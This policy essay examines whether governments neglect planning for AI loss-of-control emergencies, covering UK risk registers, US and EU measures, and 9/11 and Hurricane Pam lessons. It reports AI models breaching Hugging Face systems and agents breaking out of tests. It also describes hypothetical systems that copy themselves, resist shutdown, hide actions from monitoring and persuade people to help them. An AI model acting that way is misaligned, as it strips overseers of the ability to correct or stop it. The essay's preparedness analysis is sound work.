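# Is It Reasonable for Governments to Give AI Loss-of-Control Planning a Low Priority?

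## Loss of control and how governments plan for emergencies

Loss-of-control planning is how a government prepares for an emergency in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts outside human control. Governments make similar preparations for floods, pandemics and cyberattacks. Many keep a risk register, a ranked list of the emergencies they prepare for, scored by likelihood and impact. They also have contingency plans that set out who would do what in a given emergency, and with which powers and resources. Until late 2026, few governments had published such a plan for AI. Critics call this a failure of imagination, arguing that officials did not conceive of or take seriously a danger they could have foreseen. Defenders reply that planners have limited staff and money and cannot prepare for every speculative scenario.

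How far governments deserve criticism for giving loss-of-control planning a low priority depends partly on what people mean by "loss of control" and partly on how governments come to plan for any danger.

### What counts as loss of control

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. An AI system that a criminal steals and uses to attack a bank doesn't meet this definition, because someone still controls it. Nor does a system that ignores its instructions but stops when the operator closes the program, because the operator can easily regain control.

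Other definitions are broader. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition sets no condition about recovery, so an incident that ended within hours could meet it. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the United States is broader still. Its list of qualifying behaviour includes acting contrary to instructions, which, read literally, covers a customer-service bot granting an unauthorised refund.

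Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, surveyed these definitions and found no consensus. They instead drew 12 concrete scenarios from a review of 130 works and placed each by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). They then sorted the scenarios into three degrees of loss of control.

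*Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. Its upper limit is the economic loss at which American agencies treat an event as national in scale. The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, seems to fit this category. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, OpenAI admitted in 2026 that a combination of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems and reached its production database. The taxonomy is older than the breach, so the label is an inference from the limited damage.

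*Bounded loss of control* covers events that do great damage and are difficult but possible to contain, perhaps with heavy losses. In an invented example, an AI agent copies itself onto rented servers in several countries and keeps disrupting bank payments until cloud companies shut down whole data centres for a week to remove it.

*Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent. Stix and colleagues give human extinction as the case. Any example of how it might happen must also be hypothetical, such as a system that gains access to automated laboratories and releases pathogens that kill everyone.

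The scheme is rough, as its designers acknowledge. It uses economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, and leaves out human disempowerment as too uncertain. An outcome in which people survive but can never regain control would meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, but does not clearly fit any of the three degrees.

Even so, the degrees are useful because a claim that officials neglect loss of control may be true of one degree and false of another. A deviation like the Hugging Face breach is a cyber incident, and much of an ordinary cyber response applies whether the intruder is a person or a program. (It is not loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition.) In a bounded case, existing plans for power cuts or payment failures would deal with some of the consequences, but they would not settle who may order a data centre to switch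 off. Strict loss of control leaves nobody to carry out a response plan, so it makes little sense to complain that a government lacks one. A government could still lack prevention, or a plan to stop a bounded case from becoming strict loss of control. The dispute about contingency plans is mostly about bounded cases. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a short version of the study, warns that people who conflate the degrees risk overreacting to minor failures and preparing too little for serious crises.

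### How an emergency gets into British plans

The United Kingdom publishes much of its method, so it is a convenient example. The government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) of the most serious dangers to the country. It published the public version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. The register lists 87 single risks and 8 linked scenarios.

Every listed risk needs an owner, usually a government department. The fullest public account of how risks are added is an undated method paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published among its evidence, though some details of the procedure have changed since it was written. Under the procedure it describes, a department that wants to add a risk writes a rationale citing original sources. Lessons from an emergency or exercise, new research, or a change in the country's vulnerability can support the case.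 A steering group from across government then considers whether the scenario has consequences that no listed risk captures, whether it is much more likely than listed risks with similar consequences, and what adding it would mean for contingency planning.

The scenario must also meet the legal definition of a civil emergency or pose a serious threat to national security, and it must be harmful enough to challenge central government. The paper generally requires evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the scenario will occur in the next year. A deliberate attack can instead qualify if there is credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country is vulnerable.

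Over five years, that number comes to about 1 in 20,000, while the lowest likelihood band on the register runs up to 1 in 500. An official who put the chance of loss of control at 1 in 10,000 a year could not exclude it from the register on probability alone.

The owner next writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Planners use it to work out how much response capacity the country needs, not to forecast what will happen, and the choice of scenario affects all later planning. Before 2023 the pandemic scenario was an influenza-like illness, because planners assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases. After Covid-19 the government replaced it with a more generic pandemic scenario, and the 2026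 version assumes that up to half the population falls ill.

Departments then score the scenario. Likelihood is the chance that it happens at least once within a fixed period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. For accidents and hazards, assessors use data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attacker's intent against capability and the target's vulnerability. Impact has seven dimensions, among them human welfare, essential services, the economy and security. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) gives the likelihood scale and some of the measures behind the impact scale:

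| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

Panels of outside experts challenge the scores, and assessors rate their confidence in each one. But the scale stops at 5, so an event that killed two thousand people and one that killed everybody would get the same score for deaths. This hardly matters for floods and rail crashes, but it means the matrix cannot show the difference between strict loss of control and a bad pandemic.

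The two scores determine a risk's position on a matrix, which guided planning in the older method. Risks in the top group were likely to need a specific plan. Limited and moderate risks got generic planning for consequences common to many emergencies. For severe but less likely risks, officials decided case by case which approach to use, so being on the register did not guarantee a specific plan.

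Departments and local resilience forums, which bring together the emergency services and other responders in an area, then write response plans and build the capacity to carry them out, as the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* describes. For each catastrophic risk, there are also internal central plans that divide the work between the Cabinet Office (the ministry at the centre of government) and the lead department, according to the UK government's (2025) update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry.

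### Where an unprecedented risk drops out

The procedure does not require a risk to have a precedent. The register includes nuclear miscalculation between other states, which has never led to a nuclear war. It also includes "disease X", a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, with a catastrophic impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%. But pandemics are a familiar kind of risk, and planners know roughly what any pandemic does to hospitals and workplaces. Several of the other new or revised entries in 2026 draw on recent events. The entry on digital resilience failure uses the global IT outage of July 2024, and the one on cyberattacks against water infrastructure uses reported attacks. A risk that has no recent example and does not belong to a well-understood class can be excluded at several points in the procedure.

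The method paper lists several reasons for leaving a risk off the register, and the broadest is probably a lack of evidence to assess it. Officials place such a risk "under review" for future consideration, so it stays off the register just as it would if they had found it improbable. Loss of control is an obvious candidate. Stix and colleagues declined to estimate the likelihood of any of their scenarios, and Somani and colleagues found no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control. A department responsible for the risk would therefore struggle to estimate its likelihood at all.

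The register's fixed period excludes dangers that lie further off. Answering a parliamentary question about climate tipping points, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said in *Climate Change* (2025) that the register concentrates on acute events likely to occur over the next two to five years. Someone who expects loss of control in the late 2030s would have to score its likelihood near zero today, however severe they think it would be.

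Loss of control is also hard to classify. The scoring rules separate accidents from malicious acts, and an AI system that evades its operators has features of both. It resembles an accident because nobody intended the event, but there are no statistics to support an estimate of its likelihood, as there are for rail crashes. The rules assess malicious acts by intent and capability, which suits terrorists and hostile states, but assessors would disagree about whether a program can have "intent" in the relevant sense.

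Other rules can exclude particular degrees of loss of control. The instruction to discard highly unlikely extremes will tend to remove strict loss of control from any worst-case scenario. The rule against near-duplicates can merge a bounded case into an existing entry, since a blackout caused by AI leaves people without heat and light just as any other blackout does. Merging them is sensible if the response is the same whatever the cause, but it is a mistake if ending the emergency depends on finding and stopping the system that keeps causing it.

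Finally, officials may handle loss of control through a process other than emergency planning. The UK government separates acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency plan and response, from chronic risks, which are long-term pressures that build up gradually and are usually met with changes in policy or strategy. It removed chronic risks from the register in 2023, and its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) now covers 26 of them. When asked in a parliamentary question in February 2026 whether the next register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios, Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to the treatment of AI as a chronic risk.

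Classifying AI as a whole as a chronic risk is fair, but a sudden loss of control would be an acute event by the government's own definition. Climate change is classified as a chronic risk, while the floods and heatwaves it worsens have their own entries as acute risks. AI could be treated the same way under the 2026 guide, which requires the owners of listed risks to show how chronic risks, including AI, appear in and aggravate acute events.

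### All-hazards planning in the United States

Under all-hazards planning, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency promotes at every level of American government, a state or city writes one general plan for the tasks that most disasters create, such as warning, evacuation, shelter, medical care and communications. It adds annexes for hazards that need special measures, such as a radiation release. The federal government also organises its own help by function, with a coordinating agency for each. This approach does not depend on foreseeing the cause of a disaster, and British planners rely on the same idea when they prepare for common consequences. If an AI system brought down a power grid, much of this response would begin even if the plan did not mention AI. Tasks specific to AI, such as tracing the copies of a running system or requiring a cloud company to cut them off, would need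 an annex, and somebody would first have to decide that the hazard deserves one.

### The two positions

The critics can make their case without showing that loss of control is likely. Somani and colleagues argue that it is increasingly plausible, since researchers have seen early signs of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in advanced models, and that there is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They add that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger, so a response improvised on the day could come too late. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports a similar official warning, in a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute that Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited on 30 November 2026. The institute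 was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them. On this view, a government that plans for volcanic eruptions and a dozen kinds of infrastructure failure can also work out who would be in charge if control of an AI system were lost.

Defenders of the low priority argue that a risk register is meant to be selective. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) states that no assessment can ever identify every possible risk, and that generic capabilities let the government respond whatever the cause. A detailed plan for an event that nobody can yet describe may prepare responders for the wrong thing while taking people away from emergencies that happen every few years. Officials also now reassess risks on a rolling basis and can add one when new evidence emerges. The critics' own research partly supports this argument, since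 a planner may fairly ask what a plan would contain if experts cannot agree which capabilities lead to loss of control or what the best warning signs are. Somani and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from this disagreement and want governments to settle a shared definition and detection criteria now.

The choice between these positions depends on four questions. The first is how likely and how severe each degree of loss of control would be. The second is how much planning would help, since a plan that would change nothing is not worth writing even if a catastrophe is probable. The third is what other work the planning would displace. A few officials and an annual exercise are easier to justify than a large standing capability. The fourth is whether the planning can wait, which is safe only if a usable warning would come early enough to leave time to prepare. Someone who defends giving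 this planning a low priority can accept nearly everything the critics say about the danger and still disagree with them about whether such a warning would come in time.

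## What governments have and have not planned for

A government may have no published plan for loss of control for several reasons, and they do not all deserve the same criticism. Its officials may never have considered the danger. They may have considered it and ranked it below others, a judgement that critics can dispute on its merits. They may recognise that the danger is serious and still have no response plan. Or they may have a plan but keep it secret, so that they only appear to have neglected the danger. More than one of these can be true of the same government, since a technology ministry can study a danger for years before the emergency planners take it up.

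A public document that mentions loss of control shows that somebody in government has considered it, but the lack of a published response plan doesn't show that no plan exists, because one may be classified.

Governments have at least considered the risk of losing control of AI. In November 2023, the governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England signed a declaration that listed "unintended issues of control" as one source of substantial risk from AI, according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026. The signatories included the United States, China, Australia, Canada and the European Union. But a diplomatic declaration may never reach the people who write emergency plans, so signing one doesn't show that a government has planned for the risk.

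### Britain's emergency documents up to July 2026

Britain has the fullest public record. At the 2023 summit, the government launched what is now the AI Security Institute, whose work includes testing AI systems for behaviour that could lead to loss of control. That autumn the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also set up a Central AI Risk Function to coordinate work to make AI risks less likely and less harmful. Its remit includes loss of control, according to the House of Lords Library. The government also commissioned the RAND study by Somani and colleagues that advised agreeing a definition and detection criteria.

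In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, also raised the possibility of autonomous AI systems that evade human control in his annual threat update. He called this a potential future risk and said he was not forecasting film plots, but he thought it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm.

All of this work came from people who study AI or watch for threats. The government's emergency planning documents from the same period treat AI differently. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* of July 2025 has a four-page entry on AI that covers biased outputs, corrupted training data, disinformation, fraud, lost jobs, energy use and a possible arms race between countries. The entry acknowledges that AI may advance faster than safety measures. It also connects AI to acute emergencies such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, but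 only where people use AI to do harm. It does not discuss an AI system acting outside human control.

The analysis Jarvis pointed to in his written answer of 25 February 2026 therefore did not cover the loss-of-control scenarios he had been asked about. But he added that the technology department's own AI risk register does include loss-of-control scenarios.

That statement shows that British officials have considered the danger, but it leaves their conclusions unclear. Jarvis gave no likelihood or impact score for the scenarios, did not mention a response plan, and did not commit the government to adding the scenarios to the next national register. A scenario that stays in one department's register may inform that department's research and policy without anyone else preparing for it.

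The changes that the government made to the national register on 14 July 2026 suggest that it left this gap open. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the new edition added seven risks. Between them, that announcement and the UK government's guide to the register name these additions:

- interference in the democratic process
- cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems
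- other disruption to data infrastructure
- digital resilience failure, meaning a widespread IT outage
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas transmission network

That list already accounts for all seven, even if the police and criminal justice items overlap, so none of them can be an unnamed entry on loss of control. The 2025 edition treated AI as a chronic risk. The 2026 register therefore very likely has no separate entry for loss of control, although the government could have revised an older entry to take some account of it. In the guide's account of the changes, AI appears mainly as a tool that makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

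An AI system outside human control could still cause emergencies that the register covers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a new scenario in which a cyberattack on data centres causes up to 200 deaths and costs hundreds of millions of pounds, with recovery taking days to weeks. The digital outage scenario includes the loss of communications, emergency services, transport and financial systems. The data-centre scenario assumes that the authorities want to keep the data centre running, but in a bounded loss of control they might have to shut it down themselves to stop the AI system, and then deal with the consequences.

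The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026), published the same day, gives some idea of how the government ranked AI. Its review of risks in 2026 and beyond covers heatwaves, wildfires, drought, the expected El Niño weather pattern and energy supply. It lists AI under longer-term challenges, as a danger to the economy, jobs and social trust, alongside cyberattacks and convincing fake videos. The review is not a formal ranking, and planners had good reason to write about heatwaves in July. But it is consistent with the government having considered AI and not expecting an AI emergency soon. Up to this point, "considered and ranked low" is a reasonable description of British emergency planning, although other parts of the government took loss of control more seriously.

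### What Britain announced in the autumn of 2026

The government's public position changed over the next four months, after AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. At first, the government refused an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, that would have given the state a legal power to intervene if an AI model malfunctioned. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed the amendment in early September. TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* reports that he told the House of Lords the security services and regulators had "no specific agile statutory mechanism" to force a shutdown.

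The Cabinet Office rejected the idea of a kill switch on 11 September. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), it argued that Britain could not simply turn AI off, and that blocking a model in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is concerned about AI, also told journalists that a national switch would do little to protect a country from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

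This is a good argument against relying on a national kill switch, but a weaker argument against having one at all, because some copies of a dangerous system might be running on servers in Britain, and someone would have to get those servers disconnected. In its guidance for regulators, which the House of Lords Library quotes, the government had already called it vital to be able to intervene in an AI system's operation and potentially interrupt it, but guidance cannot give an official the power to do so.

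Clement-Jones's wording does not rule out the use of existing law. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in a serious emergency, including regulations that requisition property or prohibit activities. Ministers could perhaps use the Act to order a data centre to disconnect a customer. They would first have to be satisfied that the situation met the Act's conditions and then draft the regulations, and a contingency plan would normally settle such questions beforehand. Ministers may therefore be able to act without a dedicated shutdown power, but its absence makes a prepared plan more useful.

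A month after rejecting the kill switch, the government named loss of control as a risk that people might need legal protection from. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, it said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from AI-related risks. These risks specifically included autonomous systems that evade human oversight. The government also said it would look at how to identify and report near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

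The same announcement gives the best evidence of how far British response planning has progressed. The National Cyber Security Centre (the government's cyber defence agency) and the AI Security Institute had begun to look at how the country should respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident of this kind could move faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and would require new expertise and capabilities.

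Officials with a finished response plan would have little reason to write this. They could have been extending an older classified plan, but they admitted that they needed new capabilities, so any such plan was incomplete. The work also differs in scope from loss-of-control planning because it includes agents that are under the control of criminals or hostile states. A cyber agency and a testing institute are leading it, so it may concentrate on finding and removing an intruder and give less attention to who takes charge if hospitals or payment systems stop working.

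According to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, went further when discussing these measures with the press, saying it was "likely, if not inevitable" that AI agents would breach the country's cyber defences. A breach that defenders contain is only a deviation. Even so, a minister who expects such breaches can no longer justify the lack of a plan by calling the scenario speculative. He would have to argue something else, such as that existing cyber plans are good enough.

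On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, a group of senior ministers that he would chair himself. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also sets out four guardrails on which he wanted international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly
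- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves beneficial purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The first of these is close to the opposite of loss of control, but it is a goal for negotiations that Burnham hoped to conclude at a summit of the G20 group of large economies in November 2027. The Straits Times reports that he acknowledged the world could not wait that long to act.

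In the UK, the Prime Minister's Office announced several reviews of the government's cyber defences after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. It also promised a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December and outlined the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under tougher security rules and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Quick reporting would help officials respond to an AI emergency, but none of these measures settles who would lead the response to a loss of control or what that person could order a company to do. A cabinet committee under the prime minister has the authority to settle both questions, but its announced task is the broader one of promoting AI's benefits while managing it safely.

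By early December 2026, Britain best fit the description "recognised but without a response plan", although officials had started on part of a plan. The criticism that British planners ignore loss of control is out of date. It is still fair to ask why the response work began only in October 2026, when the technology department had been coordinating work on the risk since 2023 and RAND had delivered its study in July 2025.

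### The United States

The best-known evidence of a gap in US planning comes from *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes plausible emergencies and examines how the federal government would detect and respond to each one, and where its response could fail. In the loss-of-control scenario, a company under pressure from competitors lets an AI system do much of its AI research. The system improves rapidly and becomes able to copy itself, resist shutdown and persuade people to help it. Some employees are alarmed, but they don't know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

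Wasil and colleagues noted that AI risks were absent from the National Preparedness Report, the federal government's assessment of how ready the country is for disasters. They recommended formal plans for specific AI scenarios, with triggers for activating them. They also wanted regular drills, a hotline with staff who could recognise an AI emergency, inspectors stationed inside AI companies, and a dedicated emergency preparedness unit.

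An absence from one report does not mean that nobody in Washington had thought about the danger. The invented scenario includes national security officials who know about the possibility of runaway AI progress and don't dismiss it, but give priority to China and AI-enabled weapons. If real officials reasoned the same way, they had considered the danger by 2024 and ranked it low. The finding is also more than two years old, so it does not cover what agencies have written since.

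Later federal documents brought AI into incident response, mostly as a part of cybersecurity. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a playbook for sharing information about cyber incidents that involve AI systems. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for agencies to add AI to their existing incident-response procedures and for CISA's standard playbooks to be revised. In June 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*, President Donald Trump signed an order allowing the government to assess the national security risks of the most advanced systems before their public release.

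These steps would help most with a deviation, such as an agent that breaks into a company's network. Testing before release might also catch a dangerous system early, but a company can lose control of a system during development, as in Wasil and colleagues' scenario. An information-sharing playbook also does not give anyone the power to order a shutdown.

Congress took up the question of powers on 23 July 2026, when the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill resembles a contingency plan written as law. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes its main provisions, which cover most of what such a plan would have to settle:

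| Question for a plan | Answer in the bill |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Homeland Security secretary, acting through CISA, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| What can trigger an order? | Examples include a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitoring or gains unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model); unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
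| What can officials order? | Limits on access, less computing power, the removal of a capability, suspension or full shutdown, in proportion to the danger |
| Who carries out the order? | The developer, as soon as practicable |
| How do officials check? | Audits, operational data, on-site inspections or other forensic reviews |

The bill would also require companies to build and maintain the technical means to obey such an order. Officials could make a developer move services that depend on the affected AI to a backup or an earlier version, so that switching it off would cause less disruption. This matters for any kill switch, because officials will hesitate to shut down a system that hospitals or banks rely on.

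The bill covers much more than what the International AI Safety Report calls loss of control. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) summarises the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend. The definition does not require control to be difficult to regain. This is sensible for an emergency power, since officials would want to act while the developer can still stop the system.

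The bill is otherwise narrow. According to Anadolu Agency, it would cover only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, that are offered to outside users, and whose developer earns at least $500 million a year from the technology. It is unclear whether an order could apply to a model that the company was still testing and had not yet sold. Eastern Eye reports that one of the models in the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, was unreleased. An order to the developer also might not stop copies that had spread to someone else's servers, because the developer might not know where they were and would have no right to enter another company's data centre.

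The bill also suggests that homeland security officials currently lack a clear power to order a shutdown, since Lieu and Moran would otherwise have had little reason to write it. It is weaker evidence about planning, because an agency can prepare to work with companies voluntarily even if it can't compel them. The United States, like Britain, probably recognises the danger but has no published plan for responding to it. The American case is less certain because the evidence comes mainly from outside researchers and a bill, whereas the Cabinet Office has admitted that Britain needs new capabilities.

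### The European Union and China

The European Union recognises loss of control in its rules for AI companies. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission received in July 2025, lists it as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models undertake to assess and reduce. The EU's AI Act also allows the Commission to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, a specific power that British ministers lack. But a recall depends on the company still controlling the model, and the power does not settle who would coordinate 27 national governments in an emergency. Judging by its published rules, the EU too has recognised the risk without planning a response, though it has gone further than Britain on prevention.

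China has included AI in its general emergency planning more explicitly. Its national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, mentions AI security alongside older concerns such as cybersecurity. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which official standards and cyberspace bodies updated in September 2025, makes preventing loss of control a guiding principle. Chinese authorities have therefore recognised the danger and could add a response plan to their existing emergency system. But a mention in a general plan does not tell officials how to trace and stop a particular system. The more detailed plans beneath it may not be public, so the published documents do not show whether China has a specific plan for loss of control.

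### What a secret plan could and could not contain

Britain may well have secret plans too. The UK government acknowledges in its guide that it leaves some highly sensitive areas out of the public register. It bases its plans for the most severe risks on the classified assessment behind the register. In 2025 McCallum said publicly that MI5 was "on the case". In July 2026 the Cabinet Office said that it was updating the "War Books", a set of classified crisis plans last revised in 2004. It also announced a large home defence exercise for 2027 with a classified scenario.

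Governments have respectable reasons for keeping such plans secret. A document that listed which data centres to disconnect first, or how long that would take, would help a hostile state get around the response. But the War Books and the exercise belong to a programme for defending the country against hostile states, and an AI system that nobody directs would not fit easily into it. McCallum said his agency and its partners were thinking about what defence might require in the years ahead, which suggests early work more than a finished plan.

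Some parts of a plan are also hard to keep secret. Parliament creates new legal powers in public, so the September argument over the kill switch is fairly reliable evidence that ministers had no dedicated power to order a shutdown. A loss-of-control plan would also depend heavily on organisations outside government. AI developers would have to identify their system's behaviour, cloud companies would have to find and disconnect the copies, and hospitals and banks would have to carry on without the services they lost. Ministers could brief a few of these organisations in confidence, but they could not rehearse with all of them for long without some sign of it becoming public. Any company left out would have to work out its part during the emergency.

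## The charge of failure of imagination

"Failure of imagination" became a standard criticism of governments after al-Qaeda hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon on 11 September 2001. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official 2004 report, lists imagination as only one of four failures, alongside policy, capabilities and management.

The failure of policy was that two administrations never matched their efforts to the threat. Al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the September 11 attacks, and the Commission observed that it is hardest to mount a major effort while a problem still seems minor. The failure of capabilities was that agencies relied on institutions built for the Cold War, such as an air defence command that expected hijacked aircraft to come from overseas. The failure of management was that nobody combined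 the information about the plot that different agencies held. The acting head of the FBI learned only on the day of the attacks that the bureau had arrested an Islamic extremist who was taking flying lessons.

The 9/11 Commission found that some officials had considered before the attacks that aircraft might be used as weapons. In August 1998 intelligence agencies received a report, which they could not corroborate, that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. The same year Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said that they could send up fighters but would need the president to set the rules for opening fire, and there was no mechanism for asking him. The exercise did not clearly resolve this problem.

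The Commission wrote that the possibility of a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined". In August 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed it among the ways al-Qaeda might seize a plane, but judged it unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners also considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as too unrealistic and a distraction from the Korean war scenario they wanted to practise.

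The Commission's complaint was that no agency had a routine for turning such ideas into work. American analysts had developed one after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and the Commission reduced it to four steps:

1. Think about how a surprise attack might be launched.
2. Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible.
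4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least arrange for an earlier warning.

The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not apply this method to aircraft. The Commission believed that if its analysts had worked through the attack from the terrorists' side, they would soon have noticed that al-Qaeda needed a suicide operative who could fly a large jet. Suspects looking for flight training would then have been an obvious warning sign. Nobody drew up a list of such signs or asked agents to report them. When the FBI arrested the flight student Zacarias Moussaoui in August 2001, the CIA's leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on the warning system. Nor did anyone study how well the defences inside an aircraft would work against suicidal hijackers.

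### The four steps and loss of control

The method was designed for human enemies who hide their plans, but most of it also applies to AI. It makes a vague complaint about imagination easier to check.

Planning is most advanced on how control might be lost, since both researchers and the British technology department have scenarios for it. Work on telltale signs is less advanced. The American kill switch bill lists some, but it has not become law, and experts disagree about which signs are best.

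British testing of models and American assessments before release can collect some of the evidence, but both could miss a problem that appears only while a company uses an unreleased system internally. A reporting scheme for near misses would help reveal such problems, but Britain has only promised to consider setting one up.

Defences are the least developed part. None of the governments discussed above has published a plan that states which observation would trigger which action. In 2001 the failure began with the first step, because the analysts responsible for al-Qaeda had not thought the attack through. With AI, people have done much of that thinking, but they have done less work on the steps closer to a decision.

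### Three different complaints

People use "failure of imagination" for at least three complaints:

- Nobody conceived of the danger.
- Somebody conceived of it, but the people who mattered did not believe it.
- Officials believed it and did not act.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A government that has never thought of a danger needs more people looking for dangers, perhaps including outsiders. If officials have heard of the danger but do not believe in it, they need better evidence, or a setting where somebody makes them argue the point. If they already believe in it, more scenarios will achieve little, and they probably lack money, legal powers or a deadline.

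The record of 2001 shows both disbelief and inaction. The FAA's analysts imagined a suicide hijacking but did not believe that al-Qaeda would choose it. Clarke's exercise exposed a gap in air defence that officials left open. People can also believe in a danger but underestimate it. Presidents Clinton and Bush both told the 9/11 Commission that they understood Osama bin Laden was a danger, but the Commission doubted that they grasped how many people he might kill, or how soon. Even Clarke, in a note urging the national security adviser to imagine the day after an attack, wrote of hundreds of dead, not thousands.

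### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004 as many as 300 American officials spent eight days in Louisiana working through an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. Thirteen months later Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), the record of a hearing on the exercise by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, shows that officials had described much of the disaster in advance.

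In the scenario, Pam was a slow-moving storm with winds of 120 miles an hour that pushed water over the levees (flood banks) and left much of New Orleans under 10 to 20 feet of water. More than a million people left their homes and as many as 60,000 died. Shelters ran short of food and water, floods trapped thousands of people, and hospitals ran out of fuel for their generators. All of this happened in Katrina too, but far fewer people died, more than 1,500 according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006).

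The exercise took six years to arrange. Louisiana officials saw the need for it in 1998, after Hurricane Georges narrowly missed New Orleans, and asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for help in August 2000 and again a year later. FEMA hired a contractor in August 2001, but the September 11 attacks delayed the work, and in January 2002 the agency said it had no more money for it. Another attempt at the end of that year failed. When the money arrived in March 2004, the organisers wanted to finish before the peak of the hurricane season. Sean Fontenot, who ran planning for the state's emergency office, testified that they had 53 days to prepare an exercise that would normally take six months to a year.

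FEMA also reduced the budget, and the state responded by leaving out evacuation before the storm and the possibility that the levees would break rather than merely overflow. The organisers postponed a follow-up session planned for September 2004. They held a workshop that November and did not meet again until July 2005, a month before Katrina. By then they had only the framework of a plan.

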